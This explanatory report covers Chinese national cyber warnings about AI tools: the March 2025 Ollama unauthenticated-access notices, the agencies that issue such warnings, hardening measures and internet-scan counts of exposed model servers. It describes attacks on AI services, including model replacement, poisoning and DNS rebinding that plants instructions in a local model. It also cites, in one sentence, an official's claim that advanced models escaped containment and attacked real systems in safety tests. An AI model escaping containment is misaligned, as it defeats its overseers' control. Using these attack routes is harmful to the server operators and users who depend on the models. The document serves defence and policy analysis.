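# Chinese national cyber warnings about AI tools and attacks on AI services

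## The Chinese bodies that issue cyber warnings, and what they watch for

Several Chinese state bodies publish warnings about software flaws, malicious programs and attacks on networks. The system behind these warnings, which includes the 2017 national cyber incident plan, predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. AI became one of its subjects in early 2025. That January, attackers flooded the online service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with traffic. Private researchers tracked the attacks, including XLab, a laboratory of the security company QiAnXin. In March, official bodies warned that users were leaving Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own machine, open to the internet. Such warnings may mean that the state is turning its existing cyber monitoring towards AI, or only that AI programs have become common enough to cause the usual problems of badly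 configured software. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing who issued each warning and what that body could observe.

### DeepSeek and the rush to run it

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone with powerful enough hardware could run a copy. Chinese offices and firms began using it within weeks. China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites the think tank Zhiding's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March. Three weeks after the release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan reported using the model to track cargo, vehicles and customs seals. Guiyang, a provincial capital, connected it to a public hotline and to its emergency dispatch system.

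Much of this comes from the adopters' own announcements, and Zhiding's count does not show how many of the 72 governments ran the model on their own machines and how many rented it from a cloud provider. Private deployment was spreading among companies worldwide, according to *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, a report by NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company. It appeals because sensitive documents stay in the building, but the office takes on security work that the AI company would otherwise do.

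A server is a computer that waits for requests from other machines and answers them. One server can offer several services, each listening at its own numbered port. Ollama listens at port 11434 unless its user changes the setting, according to NSFOCUS's *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)*. Other programs use the service's API, or interface, to send it commands, such as to load a model, answer a question or delete a model. A login is a check, usually a password or a secret key, that a caller must pass before the service carries out a command. An exposed server is one whose service strangers can reach from the public internet. It may still require a login, but reports often fail to distinguish between being exposed and lacking a login.

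In a DDoS attack, which can work even against a password-protected server, the attacker has many machines send traffic to one service at the same time until it can no longer answer its real users. The machines usually form a botnet, a group of hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, that the attacker controls. The owner of an exposed server can close the port or add a login, but the victim of a DDoS attack can only filter the traffic or find the capacity to absorb it. Anyone can find exposed servers by scanning the internet, whereas seeing a DDoS attack requires access to the traffic itself or to the commands that the botnet receives.

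### Who warns, and to whom each body answers

**CNCERT/CC** is China's national computer emergency response centre. It coordinates the prevention, detection and handling of cyber incidents, which number more than 100,000 a year according to China Daily's *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future* (2022). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as non-governmental, which is misleading.

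**CNVD**, the China National Vulnerability Database, is CNCERT/CC's public register of software flaws. It takes voluntary reports from researchers and companies and draws on three partner databases, including QiAnXin's (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*).

**The Notification Centre** (the National Network and Information Security Information Notification Centre) answers to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It publishes alerts through its account on the messaging app WeChat and has its own platform for receiving reports of flaws.

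**CVERC**, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre, collects and analyses malware, so its warnings tend to concern what a malicious file does to a phone or computer. Its link with the police dates back to at least 2001. CERNET's *Viruses the Subject of New Survey* (2001) describes a nationwide virus survey that the centre, based in Tianjin, carried out under the Ministry of Public Security's sponsorship.

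**The vulnerability platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology** receives mandatory reports from companies. Under 2021 rules, the maker of a product must report any flaw there within two days of learning of it, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). When Cary and Del Rosso examined the platform in 2023, it passed these flaws to the Notification Centre and CNCERT/CC but did not publish them.

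**The Ministry of State Security** is China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It runs CNNVD, a register of security flaws separate from the similarly named CNVD, and posts on WeChat for the public about spying and leaks.

The public sees only part of what these bodies collect. The 2021 rules forbid researchers to publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they go through the product's maker and the ministries. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNVD's output fell once the rules took effect. Its section on industrial control systems listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Edwards finds in *Red Vulns Rising* that the two Chinese registers largely mirror CVE, the international list of software flaws. An AI program's absence from CNVD is therefore weak evidence that nobody has reported a flaw in it.

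Cary and Del Rosso also argue that the reports serve attackers as well as defenders, because the organisations with access to CNVD's data include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. They document this access but infer what happens to the flaws afterwards, partly from earlier statistical evidence that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws in its own register.

### The private firms

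Much of the public data on attacks comes from companies. QiAnXin, which runs the laboratory XLab, and NSFOCUS sell network protection, while Antiy specialises in malware analysis. These companies collect data with decoy machines that attract attackers, monitoring equipment on customers' networks, and programs that pose as hijacked devices to receive a botnet's commands. Such programs can sometimes record the command to attack a target as the botnet's operator sends it.

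The companies are also part of the official system. CNCERT/CC's annual report for 2020 ranked 26 firms that support its technical work, and Cary and Del Rosso found that 17 of them also supported the Ministry of State Security's register. An official notice and a company report that agree may therefore be based on the same observations.

QiAnXin's commercial interests are another reason to treat its claims with care. Its chairman, Qi Xiangdong, is also a member of China's national political advisory body. In March 2025 he proposed compulsory security requirements for large AI models, regular "health checks" for businesses, and a special fund to speed the adoption of AI security products (Ouyang, 2025, *AI advance prompting security safeguards*). Weeks later, during what *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze* (The Star, 2025) calls a nationwide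 frenzy over DeepSeek, he urged a mechanism to monitor and intercept threats. QiAnXin stands to earn money from all of these measures. Its measurements can still be sound, and other firms can check some of them, so they deserve more weight than its general statements about how dangerous AI has become.

### Four kinds of document

The warnings reach the public in four forms, which news coverage often treats as one.

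| Document | Author | Legal weight | Evidence it usually offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability record | A register such as CNVD | No order to anyone, though operators have a standing duty to deal with flaws | Product, description of the flaw, severity, a fix if one exists |
| Risk notice | A state body such as CNCERT/CC or the Notification Centre | Advice under a statutory power to warn; the same standing duty applies | List of risks and precautions, sometimes counts of exposed machines |
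| Public-education post | A ministry, chiefly State Security | None | Typical dangers, often without names or numbers |
| Company report | A security firm | None for the reader; the firm must obey rules on publication | Attack data, malware samples, dates, scan results |

The Cybersecurity Law sets out the relevant powers and duties. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the law as amended in October 2025, some months after the Ollama notices. Article 53 makes the cyberspace authorities responsible for releasing early-warning information, and Article 56 requires government departments at provincial level and above to warn the public when the risk of incidents rises. Neither article obliges operators to follow a warning, but Article 27 requires anyone who operates a network to deal promptly with flaws, viruses and intrusions. Article 61 allows a fine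 of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $7,400) for a breach, and up to 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or harm follows. Ignoring a notice is not in itself a breach, but an operator who did so would struggle to argue later that the danger was unknown.

A vulnerability record can be very short. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025), on unauthorised access to Ollama, consists of a one-paragraph description, a "high" severity rating and a note that no detailed fix is available.

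Risk notices vary more, as two from March 2026 on OpenClaw show. OpenClaw is an AI agent, software in which an AI model carries out tasks by operating files, programs and websites. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT/CC's notice described the program, listed its dangers and gave advice. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) covers the Notification Centre's alert, issued three days later, and adds that there were more than 200,000 reachable installations worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. Anyone with a scanner can check such a count, unlike a list of dangers. Zhao does not name the monitoring system that produced it.

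Public-education posts aim to change habits. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, middlemen through whom Chinese developers reach foreign AI models that are not officially available to them. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry said that some relays store users' data without adequate encryption, some substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for, and some contain backdoors into developers' devices. The Star's account does not name the operators or estimate how many there are, so readers cannot check the claim, though they can still act on the advice.

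Company reports often carry the most detail. NSFOCUS, for instance, counted five major data breaches connected with large language models around the world in January and February 2025. Chinese rules on what firms can publish discourage invention, but also give firms a reason to leave things out. Under the 2021 rules, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force, a firm that publishes a flaw must not exaggerate its dangers and must publish a remedy or precaution alongside it. It may not give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Duan and Xie put the maximum fine for a publisher at 100,000 yuan. Article 65 of the amended Cybersecurity Law raises the maximum to one million yuan and covers public information about attacks and intrusions as well as flaws.

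A company's finding is not an official notice even when a state newspaper prints it, but the original source tends to get lost as a claim is repeated. In late March 2025, Chinese newspapers and portals warned that nearly 90% of the servers running private AI models lacked proper safeguards. OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, gathers the coverage and credits the figure to "multiple reports", so it is unclear whether a ministry or a company produced it.

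### What the authorities say they watch for

Article 20 of the amended law now commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but does not assign the task to a particular body. CNCERT/CC had already moved beyond network incidents in September 2025, when it and a standards committee released a framework covering nearly thirty AI risks, from flaws in open models to loss of human control. Sheehan and Singer stress that the framework is not binding, and that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

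Two official lists of AI risks from September 2026 show different priorities. 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau, named five risks at a press conference. Wang began with the technical fragility of models. Then came advanced models that find software flaws and, in safety tests, have escaped containment and attacked real systems, followed by agents, misuse, and foreign dominance of the technology. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks in a magazine article that 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) summarises. Chen put political security first, meaning faked videos and mass-produced rumours, followed by AI-driven hacking, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, strains on social governance, and war.

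Such lists are evidence of officials' priorities, but not of what they can monitor, since an official can name a risk without being able to measure it. They also help explain why several bodies may warn about the same program. OpenClaw, for example, is on both lists. Wang worried that an attacker could take over the agent and use it as a way into a network, a bot or a spying tool. Chen listed it under the theft and leaking of secrets, alongside the risk of Chinese users entering sensitive material into foreign AI products.

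## The official notices on Ollama in March 2025

Official warnings about Ollama began about six weeks after DeepSeek released R1. CNVD published a record of a fault in the program, CNVD-2025-04094, on 1 March 2025, and the Notification Centre issued a notice two days later. CNNVD and the vulnerability platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also warned about the fault, according to QiAnXin's company magazine (奇安信, 2025), which listed all four bodies that month. In late March the Ministry of State Security warned about privately run AI servers in general.

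### What the authorities published

CNVD says the fault arises because Ollama has no login or access controls "by default", so a remote attacker can send commands to the service. It warns that an attacker could steal valuable models, feed in false information, misuse or exhaust computing power, change the system's settings, or launch further attacks.

The record has the same date for submission and publication, so CNVD gave Ollama's developers no time to prepare a fix before publication. Registers often delay publishing a flaw so that attackers do not learn of it before it is fixed, but this one was already public. The American security company Tenable had rated it critical in June 2024 in *Ollama Unauthenticated Access* (2024), the description of a check in its scanning software. The change by March 2025 was that more people in China were running Ollama.

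The Notification Centre's notice of 3 March is longer and more practical. The Centre credits the analysis to a joint research centre at Tsinghua University that catalogues the machines and services reachable over the internet. According to the notice, most people who ran DeepSeek and similar models through Ollama had kept its default configuration. Strangers could use or delete their models without logging in, and extract information about the models through the API. They could also tamper with models or disrupt the service by exploiting flaws in Ollama recorded in 2024.

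The Centre recommended five measures:

1. Let only the local machine reach port 11434, and check that this has worked.
2. Block the port at the firewall in both directions.
3. Require API keys, which are secret codes that callers must present, and admit only trusted addresses or devices.
4. Disable the commands that download, upload and delete models, and limit how often callers can use the chat function.
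5. Update Ollama to a version without the known flaws.

The Centre also asked operators to report attacks to the local police, and promised closer monitoring and further warnings. This promise is the most direct sign in the March notices that the police meant to watch AI software, but it is only a statement of intent. The notice mentions a large number of exposed servers without giving a figure. The work behind it required no new ability to observe AI, because an internet survey finds an Ollama server the same way it finds a database or a camera. QiAnXin reported that a national emergency plan published on 25 February had called for better monitoring of AI security, among other subjects. Neither CNVD nor the Notification Centre refers to the plan, and the rush to install DeepSeek explains the timing equally well.

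The State Security warning covers AI servers of all kinds. MLex's *China urges stronger security for AI models* (2025), published on 1 April, reports the ministry's statement that nearly 90 percent of privately deployed servers in China lacked adequate protection, often because their passwords were weak or missing. MLex does not say who measured this figure, which had appeared by 26 March in Chinese articles that the OECD collected. A month earlier, QiAnXin had reported that anyone could access 88.9 percent of privately deployed models without a login, and described them as "running naked" on the internet, an idiom that the March headlines also used. The ministry may have rounded QiAnXin's figure, but neither MLex nor QiAnXin connects the two.

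If the figure did come from a scan, the ministry's wording applies it too broadly. A scan counts only the servers it can reach, and many private AI servers sit behind office firewalls, so it cannot give the share of all such servers that lack protection. The mention of weak passwords raises another doubt, because a scanner can detect that a server requires no password but can find a weak one only by guessing it. Ollama has no password to guess, so this part of the warning must concern other software or be general advice.

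### How a private server becomes public

Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports from the program's documentation that after installation Ollama listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Other programs on the same machine can send commands to port 11434 and receive answers, but traffic from other machines does not reach that address. Because the API requires no login, this address is the only barrier that keeps people on other machines from using the models.

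An office that buys one powerful machine usually wants many people to use it, so the administrator changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting to 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network address the machine has. The blogger imfht points out that Ollama's documentation gives this setting as the way to share the service. Colleagues can now reach the models, still without a login.

Whether strangers can also reach an Ollama server depends on the network. A rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall is exposed immediately. An office machine usually sits behind a router that blocks unsolicited traffic unless someone sets it to forward port 11434, perhaps for staff working from home. Tunnelling tools can also let outsiders in, by opening a connection from inside the office to a relay on the internet, which passes outside traffic back through that connection. Some AI tools include this function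 and can expose a server by accident, according to *AI陷阱大揭秘丨AI配置失当酿成后门漏洞，内网数据裸奔外泄* (张, 2026), a public-education comic on the state news site Guangming Online.

Users who run Ollama's official container don't need to change OLLAMA_HOST to make Ollama reachable from outside the container. A container packages a program with everything it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so a program that listened only at that address would be unreachable from outside. Ollama's official container listens at every address instead, and the usual command for starting it connects port 11434 to the same port on the host machine.

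Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, warns in *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks!* that the container exposes Ollama to the public internet by default. This is true for an unprotected cloud server but overstated for a machine behind a router. The lab adds that the container runs as root, the account with the most privileges, which makes a break-in more serious.

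Software from other companies can also open the API. NVIDIA's NemoClaw did so when it used Ollama on a Windows machine, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). A malicious web page could then have used DNS rebinding to plant lasting instructions in the model. In DNS rebinding, the attacker lets a visitor load the page, then changes the IP address behind its domain name to one on the visitor's own machine or network. The browser treats both addresses as the same website, so it sends the page's commands to the private service.

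DNS rebinding can also defeat the local-only setting, because the browser runs on the machine from which Ollama accepts requests. Ollama was vulnerable to this before version 0.1.29, according to OSV's *GHSA-5jx5-hqx5-2vrj* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. On those older versions, a user who kept the default setting could still give an attacker access to Ollama by visiting a malicious web page.

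### What a stranger can do

A stranger who reaches an open Ollama server can manage its models much as the administrator does. The simplest abuse is to query a model while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. In a check published in March 2026, Tenable adds that the server can act as an anonymous relay. Anything the stranger has a model produce then comes from the office's address.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 for free, so copying it from a server does less harm than the official lists suggest. The harm is serious if the owner has trained the model further on internal documents. Standing instructions stored with a model can also reveal how an organisation works.

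Deleting a model puts it out of service until someone loads it again. Replacing it can do more harm, because staff may not notice. Tencent describes how an attacker could replace the original with an altered model, so that users unknowingly receive answers the attacker has shaped. CNVD probably means something similar when it refers to feeding in false information, though it does not explain the phrase.

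CNVD does not list reading other people's conversations as a risk. The missing login alone lets an attacker use and manage the models, but Ollama's API has no command that returns what earlier users asked. A second flaw can expose that data. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-7482, which lets an attacker read data from the server's memory.

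At first there was little evidence that strangers were doing these things. On 13 March 2025 NSFOCUS wrote that attackers were already using the fault, but gave no cases. imfht set up a decoy that imitated Ollama on a rented Tencent server. The first probe came within a day, and about 310 requests followed over roughly ten days. Forty-six were for the list of models, and none was an attempt to take or change anything. One decoy over ten days cannot rule out attacks elsewhere, but it shows how quickly people looking for open servers can find a new one.

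Later evidence is stronger. Cornelißen reports that in November 2026 the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of open Ollama servers and found signs that strangers had accessed more than half of them. Some lists contained names that outsiders had apparently left as markers, and others contained models loaded from a bare IP address. This method misses anyone who only asked a model questions, because that adds nothing to the list.

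In February 2025, Baidu's security team reported break-ins at Chinese companies that had left ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, open without a login. According to a summary in QiAnXin's magazine, the intruders made the tool load a malicious model file, which gave them control of the machine and a route into the company's network. The attack depended on a weakness in how ComfyUI loads files, so it would not necessarily work on an open Ollama server.

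### A flaw in the software or a mistake by the operator

CNVD is right that Ollama does not ask for a login by default, but its wording is misleading about the danger, because other machines cannot reach Ollama by default either. The Notification Centre's wording is less accurate still. It blames the risk on users not changing the default configuration, when an ordinary installation left unchanged cannot be reached from other machines. Tenable concludes the opposite, that if a scanner finds Ollama on a network, someone has changed the default setting. That is closer to the truth, though it overlooks people who started the container as instructed and never saw the setting.

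The phrase also suggests that Ollama has a login that careless users have left off, but Tencent found no official one. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (February 2026) reported that the developers had made clear they did not plan to add one.

Organisations that catalogue flaws nevertheless treat the missing login as a defect in the product. CNVD files it as a general software or hardware flaw, and GitLab's security advisory database lists it as a critical "authentication bypass" in versions up to 0.12.3. The word "bypass" fits poorly, because there is no check to get around. Readers could also infer from the version number that updating fixes the problem. NSFOCUS counts every version as affected, and Cornelißen still found no login on the local API in November 2026, so 0.12.3 was probably the newest version when someone wrote the entry. NSFOCUS also adds the words "Due to Improper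 Configuration" to the title of CNVD's record, which shifts the blame to the operator.

The argument for calling it a flaw is that Ollama's developers know people share the service, since they tell users how to open it to other machines. They could make Ollama accept connections from other machines only after the owner sets a password. This change would protect everyone who installs the new version, including administrators who never read security notices.

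On the other side, imfht says that many programs meant for one machine leave logins to separate software, and that Ollama's developers recommend doing so. imfht also thinks a company that finds its Ollama server on the public internet has a bigger problem than Ollama. If nobody stops a development team from exposing a model, the team can expose a customer database in the same way, and a login in Ollama would not prevent that.

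*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, an empirical study of model servers on the public internet, attributes their security problems to both insecure defaults and misconfiguration. With Ollama, operators or companies that package the program usually expose the server through misconfiguration. Because the developers chose not to offer a login, a small mistake then gives outsiders full access.

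Whether the problem is a software flaw or a configuration mistake determines who has to act. Developers repair a software flaw, and operators need only install the update. Each operator has to find and correct a configuration mistake on their own servers. If an installer such as NemoClaw opened the port, its maker has to change the installer, or each new user will repeat the exposure. Calling the problem a flaw may do harm if administrators respond by waiting for a fix. CNVD had no fix to offer in March 2025, and operators have a legal duty to deal with flaws whatever the developers decide.

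The dispute is also an old one in computer security. It does not depend on how a language model behaves, and a database without a password raises the same questions. The existing system for software flaws could handle the problem without changes, which is evidence against reading the March notices as the start of a new kind of monitoring.

### Securing an office server, measure by measure

In a hypothetical example, a district office runs DeepSeek-R1 through Ollama on one machine with a powerful graphics card. Forty employees use it through Open WebUI, a chat page that runs on a second machine. The administrator set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 so that the two machines could connect. Later, the office's router began forwarding port 11434 so that a contractor could work from home. The administrator has now read the notices.

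The administrator first checks where Ollama is listening, using the command NSFOCUS gives for Linux machines, `sudo netstat -tulpn | grep 11434`, which lists whatever is using the port. The result is 0.0.0.0:11434, which shows that Ollama accepts traffic at all of the machine's addresses. NSFOCUS says this means the service is open to the public network, but the result alone doesn't establish that. To find out whether the internet can reach Ollama, the administrator switches a phone to mobile data and opens the office's public address with the port number. A short message confirms that Ollama is running, so the server is exposed. The administrator removes the forwarding rule from the router before doing anything else.

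The Notification Centre's first measure is to limit Ollama to local access by setting OLLAMA_HOST back to 127.0.0.1. This blocks connections from the internet and from other computers in the office, including any infected with malware. It also cuts off the Open WebUI chat page, so the administrator moves the page onto the same machine as Ollama and gives each employee an account. Other programs and users on that machine can still send Ollama commands without a login. Attackers can also target the chat page. Tencent describes one of the page's flaws, from 2024, that let someone upload a file to any folder on the server and then take control of the server.

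Once Ollama listens only locally, blocking port 11434 at the firewall is a safeguard in case someone later changes that setting. The block would not have been enough by itself. A firewall at the edge of the office does not block connections between machines inside it. A firewall on the server may also fail to protect a container, because Docker, the most common container software, writes its own forwarding rules, which can take effect before the firewall's. Blocking one port also does not stop a tunnelling tool that sends its traffic through another, so the comic on Guangming Online advises offices to ban such tools.

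The contractor still needs access from home. The notice recommends API keys, but Ollama cannot check them on its local API, so the administrator installs a reverse proxy. This program receives each request first and passes it on only if the caller's key is valid. Ollama stays at 127.0.0.1 behind the proxy. The proxy keeps out anonymous callers as long as no other route leads to port 11434. Someone who steals the contractor's key can still get in, so the connection needs encryption to keep the key from being read in transit.

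Allowing only listed IP addresses reduces the risk further. However, this is awkward for people whose home IP address changes, and it does not help if the contractor's own computer is infected. NSFOCUS suggests setting the list in two Ollama configuration files, config.yaml and settings.json. None of the other advisories mentions these files, and Ollama takes its network setting from OLLAMA_HOST, so an administrator who relied on this step without testing it might have left access unrestricted. It is safer to set the list in the firewall or the proxy.

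**Dangerous commands.** The Notification Centre also advises disabling the commands that download, upload and delete models. Ollama has no simple setting for this either, but the proxy can allow only chat requests. The administrator then manages the models while logged in to the machine itself. Someone with a stolen key can no longer delete or replace DeepSeek-R1, but can still use up the graphics card's time. A limit on requests per minute reduces this misuse but doesn't prevent it.

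Updating Ollama removes flaws that the developers have repaired. One of these, CVE-2024-37032, let an attacker run commands on servers older than version 0.1.34, according to Tencent. Updating alone would not resolve CNVD's complaint, because it does not add a login. Some flaws also stay open for a long time. In May 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports software flaws, told Ollama's developers about a way to crash the server without logging in. It published the details in July 2026 as a zero-day, meaning a flaw with no available fix, in *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026). The local-only setting and the proxy give some protection against this flaw, because an attacker has to reach Ollama to use it.

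These steps do not undo anything that happened while the port was open. The administrator checks the list of models for unfamiliar names or unknown sources, but this check could miss a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that an attacker may have replaced under the same name. Deleting the model and downloading it again from the official library is quicker than proving it is genuine. If the office kept its firewall records, they may show which outside addresses connected. In its notice, the Notification Centre asks the office to tell the local police if the records point to an attack. Such reports would give the police details that an internet scan cannot, such as what the intruder did and which organisation was affected.

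## What internet scans say about exposed model servers

In March 2025 the Notification Centre warned of a large number of exposed Ollama servers but did not say how many. Security companies have published counts ranging from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. They counted different things over different lengths of time, so comparing the totals over time does not show whether exposure has grown or shrunk.

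### How a scan finds a model server

IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a company to scan every public one. The American company Censys does this and sells tools that use the results, according to Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (2026). To look for Ollama, a scanner sends a connection request to port 11434 at each address and records which addresses accept it.

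The scanner then has to identify the program that is listening. Ollama is easy to identify because it responds to a request for its front page with a short message that it is running. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes such programs as discoverable by design, since they use predictable ports and reply at well-known web addresses. The scanner next requests the list of installed models. If the server returns the list, it accepts requests from strangers without a login. Finally, the scanner looks up the server's IP address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries and network operators.

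Every step can produce errors. A scan of port 11434 misses an Ollama server that its owner has moved to another port or placed behind a tunnel. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses to try one by one. Cornelißen therefore tells owners to check these routes themselves, even if a test of the usual port finds nothing. The scanner's location can also matter, because a scanner in the United States cannot find a server that accepts traffic only from Chinese addresses.

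Decoys cause the opposite error, because they are built to pass for real servers. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four that researchers ran from June to September 2026, two in a Frankfurt data centre and two on a university network. A scanner that took them for real servers would have added the Frankfurt pair to Germany's total. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys, some imitating Ollama, that Matt Lenhard of the company Vectoral put online in late October. They were running when the security company Rapid7 ran its scan on 10 November. These are small numbers, but nobody knows how many decoys there are, because the people who run them have good reason to keep the addresses secret.

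Companies also disagree about what "open" means. Some count any address that returns Ollama's greeting, while others count only those that return the list of models. The results differ when a proxy lets the greeting through but requires a key for everything else. Rapid7 only read the lists. Sending a prompt to a model could show whether outsiders can use it, but that would mean using somebody else's hardware without permission.

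The country a scan assigns to a server is also an estimate. If a Chinese company rents a server in Frankfurt, a scan counts it as German, even though a Chinese notice might reach its owner. Identifying the owner is harder still. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with Censys, found no network-type label for 16 to 19 percent of the hosts, depending on the classification. Even a complete label often names only the internet provider, which must then work out which customer runs the server.

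### Counts from before the notices

UpGuard (2025), an American security company, found about 7,000 addresses with an exposed Ollama API. Its page is dated 25 July 2025 but describes DeepSeek's R1 as released the previous week, which puts the count in late January, about five weeks before the first notice. Another company, Laava, had found around 4,000 less than three months earlier.

UpGuard also read the models' names and found some version of DeepSeek running at 700 of the addresses, including R1 at 434. The number of exposed addresses had grown by about 3,000 while R1 was barely available, so the rush to install DeepSeek did not start the problem, though it may have made it worse afterwards.

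In a company magazine printed on 26 February, QiAnXin (2025) reported that its Hunter platform, which catalogues machines on the internet, had recorded 8,971 Ollama servers, of which 6,449 were active. Anyone could use 88.9 percent of the active servers, or about 5,730, without a login. That is 64 percent of all the servers on record.

QiAnXin does not say whether it counted servers in China or worldwide. Hunter can do both, and in the same issue QiAnXin used it to count equipment worldwide affected by a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. The 6,449 active servers are also close to the 7,000 that UpGuard had found worldwide a few weeks earlier, which suggests that QiAnXin's count was worldwide. It could still have covered only China if installations there multiplied in February.

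Scan totals also depend on whether a company counts "assets" or IP addresses, because one address can offer several services. In the firewall count, Hunter listed 44,223 affected assets at 24,427 addresses, so reporting assets instead of addresses would nearly double the total from the same scan.

### Why the later totals differ so widely

Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Not all of them were online at the same time. About 63,000 hosts, or 36 percent, appeared only once. Another 23,000 or so, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 percent of all sightings. SentinelLABS treats this group as the steady core.

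This kind of total can be too high because many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. If a home server received a new address every week and the scanner found it each time, it would count as about 42 hosts over 293 days. More than half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, so the overcount could be large. SentinelLABS does not estimate how many separate machines it found.

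Counts over a shorter period are much lower. The blog Hive Security cites a Censys count of just over 10,600 exposed Ollama servers, about a sixteenth of the total that Censys and SentinelLABS produced together. On 11 May 2026 a researcher on longform.social compared Censys with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and arrived at 25,000 to 30,000. In February, LeakIX had reported 12,269 servers that required no login. Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers in November. The lowest figure, just over 1,100, comes from a 2025 Cisco study that also used Shodan, according to TechInformed.

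The highest count of exposed Ollama servers comes from the security company Cyera, which warned in May 2026 that a flaw in Ollama put more than 300,000 of them at risk. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's response team, repeated the figure without explaining how Cyera obtained it. The figure is hard to believe as a count of servers online at the same time. Two months later, Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software of all kinds. The largest group, 113,926, ran n8n, a program that connects AI models to other services. Hinton reports that this was more than twice the number for OpenClaw, which came second. If Censys included Ollama, it can have found at most about 57,000 Ollama servers. Cyera may have added up sightings over a long period or used a looser search. Its figure is also a poor guide to how many servers had the flaw, since that depends on which version of Ollama each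 one ran.

Decoys may explain part of the difference between the lower counts. Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should leave out likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. If Rapid7 removed them from its total and LeakIX did not, LeakIX's figure would be higher even without any change between February and November.

### China's share

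Four of the scans give a figure for China.

| Scan | Period | What it counted | Total | In China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | Probably late January 2025 | Addresses running DeepSeek on an exposed Ollama server | 700 | 171 | 24.4% |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, roughly March to December 2025 | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 | About 52,500 | Just over 30% |
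| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers with no login | 12,269 | 1,712 | 14.0% |
| Rapid7, as reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 | 1,130 | 14.7% |

UpGuard's 24.4 percent is China's share of exposed servers running DeepSeek. China's share of all 7,000 exposed addresses in January 2025 is unknown, because the 171 counted in China (2.4 percent of the total) don't include Chinese servers running other models.

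The Hacker News (2026) reported that about 30 percent of the exposed hosts were in China. It also wrote that the "vast majority" were there, which contradicts its own figure, since nearly 70 percent were elsewhere. Of the hosts in China, SentinelLABS placed 30 percent in Beijing and another 21 percent in Shanghai and Guangdong combined.

China's share is about twice as high in the SentinelLABS study as in the two later scans. Servers in China may have changed address more often than those elsewhere, which would raise China's share of a total collected over many months. LeakIX and Rapid7 may have missed Chinese servers that SentinelLABS and Censys could reach, or China's actual share may have fallen by early 2026. SentinelLABS could test the first explanation by reporting China's share of the 23,000 steady hosts, since a server that keeps its address counts only once.

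LeakIX and Rapid7 both found that China is one of several countries with a similar number of open servers. In February the United States had the most, with 1,829, followed by China, France and Germany. In November Germany had the most, with 1,306, and China had only 33 more than the United States. The scans therefore do not support the idea that careless installation is a particularly Chinese problem.

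### Where "nearly 90 percent" may have come from

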